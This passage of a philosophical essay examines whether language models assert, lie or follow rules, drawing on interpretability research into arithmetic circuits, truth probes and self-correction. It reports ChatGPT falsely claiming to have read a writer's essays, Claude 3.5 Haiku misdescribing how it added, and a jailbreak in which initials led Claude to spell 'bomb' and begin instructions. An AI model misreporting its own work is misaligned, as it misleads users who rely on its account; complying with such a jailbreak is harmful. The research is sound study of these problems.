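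The example shows that a listener can rely on words without knowing whether anyone asserted them. The computer itself may not have asserted them, since the airport may be speaking through it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call an assertion made on behalf of someone else a proxy-assertion. They reject proxy-assertion as a general account of chatbots, and they also reject the fictionalist idea that chatbots do not really assert anything. They look at how the ability to assert develops and conclude that there is room for an intermediate category, proto-assertion, and they place chatbots in it.

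In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for making assertions. The asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that one trained further for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second. The first requirement depends on what training selects for, and the second on whether a machine can bear the consequences of being wrong.

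These distinctions matter when a chatbot describes itself. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić discuss it at length. When Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, and it attributed to her lines she had never written.

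On Stone and Stojnić's view, the reply was false. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, it was neither true nor false, although Guinzburg could have acquired a false belief by treating it as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have an awkward time describing what went wrong, since the obvious description is that the text said ChatGPT was reading the essays when it was not. They could say that forming beliefs from the text is unreliable, but to explain why, they would have to use the meaning that readers pretend it has.

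Calling the reply a lie requires more than showing that it is false. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she believes to be false, and many philosophers add that she must intend to deceive. If a model's sentences are meaningful only in the way photocopies are, they can be false but cannot be the model's lies. If the model makes proto-assertions, it may be fair to correct it as one corrects a child, without accusing it of dishonesty. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* that chatbots have beliefs and make assertions. If they are right, chatbots could lie, but one that believed it was reading the essays would only have been mistaken.

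A model that prints that the Danube flows into the Baltic because nothing in it represents where the river goes has not lied, even if it can make assertions. Calling this a lie would begin to make sense only if some internal state represented the Black Sea as the right answer while the model printed "Baltic."

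## What experiments on trained networks show about rules, mistakes and falsehood

Researchers can look for such a state. When a developer publishes a network's weights, anyone can record every number the network computes, change some of them and rerun the computation, which no neuroscientist can do with a child who is adding. But if the weak claim is true, nobody can tell from these numbers alone which outputs are right, so researchers need a standard before they can count mistakes. Arithmetic is a good place to start because hardly anyone disputes the standard.

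### Correct sums without the rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave language models a written rule for addition and tested whether they applied it. The rule works on two numbers, a carry and a string that will become the answer. At each step, the model must add the last digits of the two numbers to the carry, write the resulting digit at the front of the string, work out the new carry, and remove the last digits. It must also write down all four values at each step. Longer sums need more steps, but the rule stays the same.

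Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right but only 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero. The correct answers are more revealing than the wrong ones. In only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums were the written steps correct too. (An appendix mentions a more lenient scoring that found no correct execution at all, which seems to conflict with the figure of 24.) This is what Qwen wrote for 55900 + 40560:

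| Numbers left to add | Correct carry and string | Qwen's carry and string |
|---|---|---|
| 55900, 40560 | 0, empty | 0, empty |
| 5590, 4056 | 0, "0" | 0, "0" |
| 559, 405 | 0, "60" | 0, "00" |
| 55, 40 | 1, "460" | 0, "000" |
| 5, 4 | 0, "6460" | 0, "0000" |
| 0, 0 | 0, "96460" | 0, "00000" |

Qwen then added an unnecessary step with a carry of 1, which would have made the sum 100000. On the next line it gave the correct answer, 96460. Over all its steps, Qwen removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but its carry was correct only 49.4 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit.

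The model's answer conforms to the rule for addition, but it cannot have come from the steps the model wrote down. To show this, Barman and colleagues had to supply two standards, arithmetic for the sum and a reference list for the steps. Even if the steps had been perfect and met both standards, Kripke's sceptic could still have asked which rule the model was following. Someone who explains rules by shared practice would want a different test, such as whether the model would rewrite its steps when someone pointed out the zeros.

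The ten models in the study are all open, and none is a frontier model. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts is far more capable. The decline at 35 digits therefore shows only how these models performed under these conditions, and it does not support the strong claim.

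Barman and colleagues also conclude from Kripke that a good score on further examples can't establish that a model has learned the intended rule. They expect a system that has learned the rule to get gradually worse as the numbers grow, and they treat a sudden collapse as a sign that it hasn't. This is a sensible practical test, but the sceptic would accept neither inference. A model that got every 35-digit sum right might depart from addition at 36 digits, and one that failed might mean addition but make slips, as most people would if they added 35-digit numbers in their heads.

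### How a network goes on from its examples

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and then tested it on longer ones. It got 76 per cent right within its training range and none beyond it. A second version, which also received each digit's column position, got 92 per cent right within the range, 73 per cent with one or two extra digits, and 34 per cent with three or four. The column information helps the network line up units with units and tens with tens, however long the numbers are, but it contains no instructions for adding or carrying.

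Both versions trained on sums of the same kind, so the difference between them came from the design of the network. Those who answer Kripke by saying that some functions are simpler or more natural than others should welcome this result, because it shows how something besides the examples can favour one continuation. But the design explains only what each network does with a 21-digit number. The researchers had to compare the networks' answers with addition to say that the second version continued *better*.

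*Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a built-in preference can exclude some of the rules that fit an example. Suppose a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It may reverse every list, or it may be a quus-like function that reverses short lists and leaves longer ones alone. We can exclude the second possibility by requiring two symmetries. The result must be the same whether we replace items with others before or after applying the function, and it must also be the same whether we remove items before or after.

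One example then settles every case. Removing the 4 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the result for the full list. By the same reasoning, [4, 3] must become [3, 4] and [2, 4] must become [4, 2], so 3 comes before 4 and 4 comes before 2. The only possible result is [3, 4, 2]. Lewis and colleagues admit that the sceptic could ask the same question about the symmetries themselves. They have shown that one example is enough once we have decided what kind of function to look for. A network with these symmetries built in has them because somebody made that decision.

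Some departures from a rule are so rare that a test is likely to miss them. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, discuss a small network that added five-digit numbers but failed on cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the units column sets off another in every column to its left. They then trained a network whose whole method they could check, including how it handled such cases, and reported that they knew of no way it could fail. This is good evidence against the view that networks can only learn rough patterns. But it doesn't supply a standard of correctness, because we could also describe the earlier network as perfectly computing a function that differs from addition in a few cases.

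### Rotations and rules of thumb

If a network's outputs do not settle which rule it follows, its internal method might. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned modular addition. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) summarises the network's method as converting addition into rotation around a circle.

Their network used a circle of 113 positions, but a circle of ten shows the method. Each step is 36 degrees, so 5 is at 180 degrees and 7 is at 252. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn and 72 degrees more, which is the position of 2. So 5 + 7 = 2 on this circle. The network does not store angles directly. It uses their sines and cosines, which it can combine by a rule from school trigonometry:

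cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

It then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.81. To widen the gap, the network adds scores from circles with steps of other sizes. With a circle of 108-degree steps added, 2 scores 2.00 and no other answer scores more than 0.50.

The network trained on about a third of the possible sums. At first it memorised them and did badly on the rest. Much later in training it switched to the circles and got nearly all the sums right. The examples had stayed the same and both methods fitted them, but training also penalised large weights, which put memorising at a disadvantage. Throughout, the researchers could say which answers were right because they had the full table.

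Larger models seem to use related methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that rises as it circles. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less tidy method in four language models. They looked for the neurons (units that each produce one number) that mattered most to simple sums. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others might be active because the first number is even. Each makes 158 slightly more probable, and together they usually make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for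 one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more of these neurons applied to the sums a model got wrong than to the sums it got right. They had expected that a model might get a sum wrong because too few applied. Instead, the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model got the sum wrong. Right and wrong answers therefore came from the same kind of process with slightly different numbers, as we would expect from step 2 of the argument. The researchers could tell the right answers from the wrong ones because they already knew the sums. They had even located the relevant parts of each model by using only sums that the model got right.

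They also acknowledge that people defined the patterns. A neuron that responds to even totals could be a rule of thumb or part of a circle with two positions. Calling the whole process a set of heuristics suggests that the model lacks a rule, while calling it addition by rotation suggests that it has one. The neurons' activity may fit both descriptions equally well.

### The right sum and the wrong month

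*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places around the circle in which it represents the months. The same 28 neurons in one layer do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 per cent to 24 per cent.

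To test this account, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. They did the same with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as the one about twenty months after October, where the correct total is 30. In 63 per cent of these interventions, the model answered the sum with the correct total for the month question. This suggests that it had often added correctly and then gone wrong when turning the total into a month.

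A pupil could make the same mistake by adding correctly and then miscounting on the calendar. An interpreter can therefore explain the mistake in the way Dennett asks for when a belief is false, with evidence from inside the machine. The researchers had to supply the calendar themselves, since nothing in the network specifies that August is month 8 or that 30 should become June. But their description also predicted what the model would do when they copied its states, so not just any description would have worked.

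Their evidence fits two descriptions of what these neurons do. When the researchers copied a state that should have produced 14, the model sometimes answered 114. If the neurons' job is to compute the whole total, 114 is a mistake, and the state they produced may be at fault. If their job is to compute only the last two digits, the state was correct and something later filled in the wrong hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 might appear because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. The choice between the two descriptions is like the one about the 8-bit adder's output of 44. A teleosemanticist could try to decide between them by finding out which job led training to keep these neurons, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

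### A false account of a correct sum

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They examined "features", patterns of activity that tend to occur with a recognisable kind of input or output. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One adds the rough sizes of the numbers and gives a total near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

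When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign that it had worked this way. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but learned to add by a separate process.

This matters to the view that a participant in a practice must be able to give reasons. The researchers compared the model's reply with the mechanism and found that it is false as a report of what happened inside the model. But it is a good justification, because it explains why 95 is the right answer using the method schools teach. Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 may justify it by counting, even though she didn't count. Baker and Hacker hold that someone who follows a rule can cite it to justify what she did, and this needn't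 be a claim about her neurons. Which verdict on the model's reply matters depends on whether the questioner wanted a report or a justification.

The same study found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. It also helped the model complete a table of astronomical observations. The feature therefore has uses outside arithmetic, which Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine lacked. But these uses are all in text, so they will not persuade someone who objects that the model does not pay wages or measure anything.

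### Reading truth from a network's states

Researchers who want to detect lies have looked for internal states that separate true sentences from false ones. The usual tool is a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers in one layer of the network:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence. The researchers label many sentences true or false, then adjust the weights w and the constant b until the formula gives true sentences positive scores and false ones negative scores. If the formula also works on new sentences, the network's states carry information that distinguishes the two groups.

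The labels are one obvious way in which the experimenters supply the standard. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that seems to do without them. It gives the probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "The Danube does not flow into the Black Sea", without saying which is true. The probe must give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, and it must not give both a probability of a half. These conditions still hold if we swap the two probabilities in every pair, so a probe that tracks falsehood meets them as well as one that tracks truth. Somebody has to check a few known facts to find out which end of the scale is "true".

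Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raise a deeper objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). Many properties besides truth could separate the two groups, such as being commonly believed or being what a reliable website would say. A probe could learn any of these and still score well on ordinary facts. This resembles the problem of the frog's signal, because truth and the other property coincide on nearly all the examples. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes of both kinds, which failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to simple negations.

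Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and the probes had not yet answered it. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text could have no use for the truth, because keeping track of the truth might help it predict.

Later work partly answers the objection about negation. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), not all language models have a consistent way of separating true from false, but more capable models do better, especially with negated sentences. This supports the view that prediction can lead a network to track the truth. But the network could instead be tracking a property such as "commonly believed", which negation also reverses.

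von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to pull truth apart from its rivals. They had three models answer questions in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other characters who reject established facts, and collected 8,916 replies. They then tested eight existing probes. Many failed to mark the characters' false answers as false, particularly when the researchers placed true and false answers after the same description of the character. A probe could no longer succeed in this test merely by noticing that the model was playing a role.

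To find out what the probes were tracking, they built three more tests in which truth conflicted with a rival property. In one, the question was "What is 7 + 6?" and the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", followed it. Another test used a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In the last, earlier examples made a false answer the more likely continuation. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training examples included correct answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

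So some internal states can help separate true answers from false ones even when likelihood, obedience and a character's opinions favour the false answer. This is better evidence than earlier probes provided, though it excludes only the rival explanations the researchers thought of. It also leaves open what the model itself would be wrong about. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says in the role of a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts this belief, even when it suits the character. They chose this definition for safety, since a false answer can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. Their definition departs from ordinary usage, because most people would not say that an actor playing a flat-earther is lying.

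They also discarded every question the assistant got wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to recover knowledge the model has, but it means the model's default belief is true in every case they tested. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a probe tracks what is true or what the model believes. To tell these apart, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. Suppose a model always says that the Danube flows into the Baltic. If a probe marked this sentence as true, that would be some evidence that the model had a false belief, and so had made a mistake of its own. If the probe marked it as false, the model would seem to have information that it does not use in its answers.

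### When an internal state misrepresents

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), sets three conditions for saying that a network's state represents some property of its input. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A probe alone tests only the first. To test the others, researchers must change the state and see whether the output changes as it would if the input had been different.

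Several experiments on arithmetic change a value inside the model and check whether its answer changes as predicted. For the question "what month is four months after March?", the model's internal total is 7 and the answer is July. Feucht and colleagues describe setting the total to 6, which should change the answer to June. Interventions of this kind generally shifted the model's answers towards the predicted ones, but the researchers had to make the relevant signals ten times stronger than normal, which suggests the model does not rely on those signals alone.

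A defender of the strong claim could object that these conditions are too easy to meet. In the 8-bit adder, the wire between two columns carries information about whether there was a carry, the next column uses that information, and an engineer can force the wire to the wrong value. The adder would then count as representing a carry. Harding's conditions are about use in a task, and the experimenter specifies the adder's task. The conditions can help us find out what a network represents, given a task, but they do not show that the task is the network's own.

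A state that goes wrong without anyone interfering is more telling. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* contains a possible case. The model has features, active by default, that lead it to output that it can't answer. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, what the researchers call "known answer" features suppress this default, and the model outputs "Basketball". When someone asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the default, and the model outputs an apology. If the researchers artificially activate the "known answer" features, the model outputs a random sport for Batkin, in one case chess.

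When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So these features normally carry information about what the model can answer, and the model uses that information, but here they were active when it had no correct answer to give. If they represent "I know the answer", they misrepresented the model's own knowledge before the researchers intervened.

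But "known answer" is the researchers' label, and the features might instead represent "this is a familiar name". Karpathy's name is familiar, so the features would then have been correct, and the mistake would lie in the connection between recognising a name and deciding to answer. Neander and Millikan disagree in the same way about the frog. On Neander's approach, we would look at what the features respond to, which may well be familiarity. On Millikan's, we would ask why responding to the features was successful in training, which was presumably because the model could give a correct answer. If Millikan is right, this is a misrepresentation by a standard that came from the model's own history. That would refute the strong claim, but the refutation depends on a theory of content as well as on the experiment.

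Herrmann and Levinstein proposed stricter standards in 2024 for calling a state a belief. The state should be mostly accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across different subjects, and affect what the model does. Researchers can check accuracy only against facts they already know, but they could test the other three conditions even where nobody knew the truth.

### Models that correct themselves

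For those who require more than misrepresentation, it matters whether a model can detect its own errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues found questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false claim to support it, such as a false factorisation of a prime number. When the researchers presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models had apparently committed to an answer in the first few words and then produced whatever would support it.

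This favours interpretationism, because one can now say that the model made a mistake by the standard of its own later answers. Those later answers could also be wrong. When two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the conflict does not show which, so the researchers had to use arithmetic to decide.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) shows the same gap. Earlier studies had reported that models improve their answers when asked to review them, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which in effect told it which answers were wrong. Without this help, GPT-4's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89 after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A model that revises whenever it is asked to is responding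 to the request rather than checking its answer in Pettit's sense.

These are old models, and a later one changed course without being asked. A paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out "bomb" from the initials of other words and starting to explain how to make one. The model then refused at the start of its next sentence. It had assembled the word letter by letter, with no internal state that combined the letters, so nothing had flagged the request as harmful. Once the model had written the words, they activated its features for harmful requests, and starting a new sentence gave it an opportunity to change direction.

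The model behaved at least superficially like Pettit's cowboy. It produced text automatically until its own output activated a state that led it to stop. But the standard that the first sentence violated was Anthropic's policy on dangerous requests. Defenders of the selection view can add that training made the policy part of how the model works, so the model now departs from and returns to a standard it acquired through its own history.

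Developers have since trained models to check their work. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported that a model began to re-examine its earlier steps during training, although nobody had given it examples of this. Training rewarded the model mainly for final answers that passed an automatic check, which for mathematical problems compared them with an answer key. Re-examining steps led to more matches, so training strengthened it. This is close to what Dretske and Shea require for a learned function, and it is a better case of self-correction than a model that merely obeys a request to try again. But the answer key determined what the model learned to treat as an improvement. If the key had followed Kripke's quus rule for sums, the model would presumably have learned to recheck 68 + 57 and change 125 to 5.
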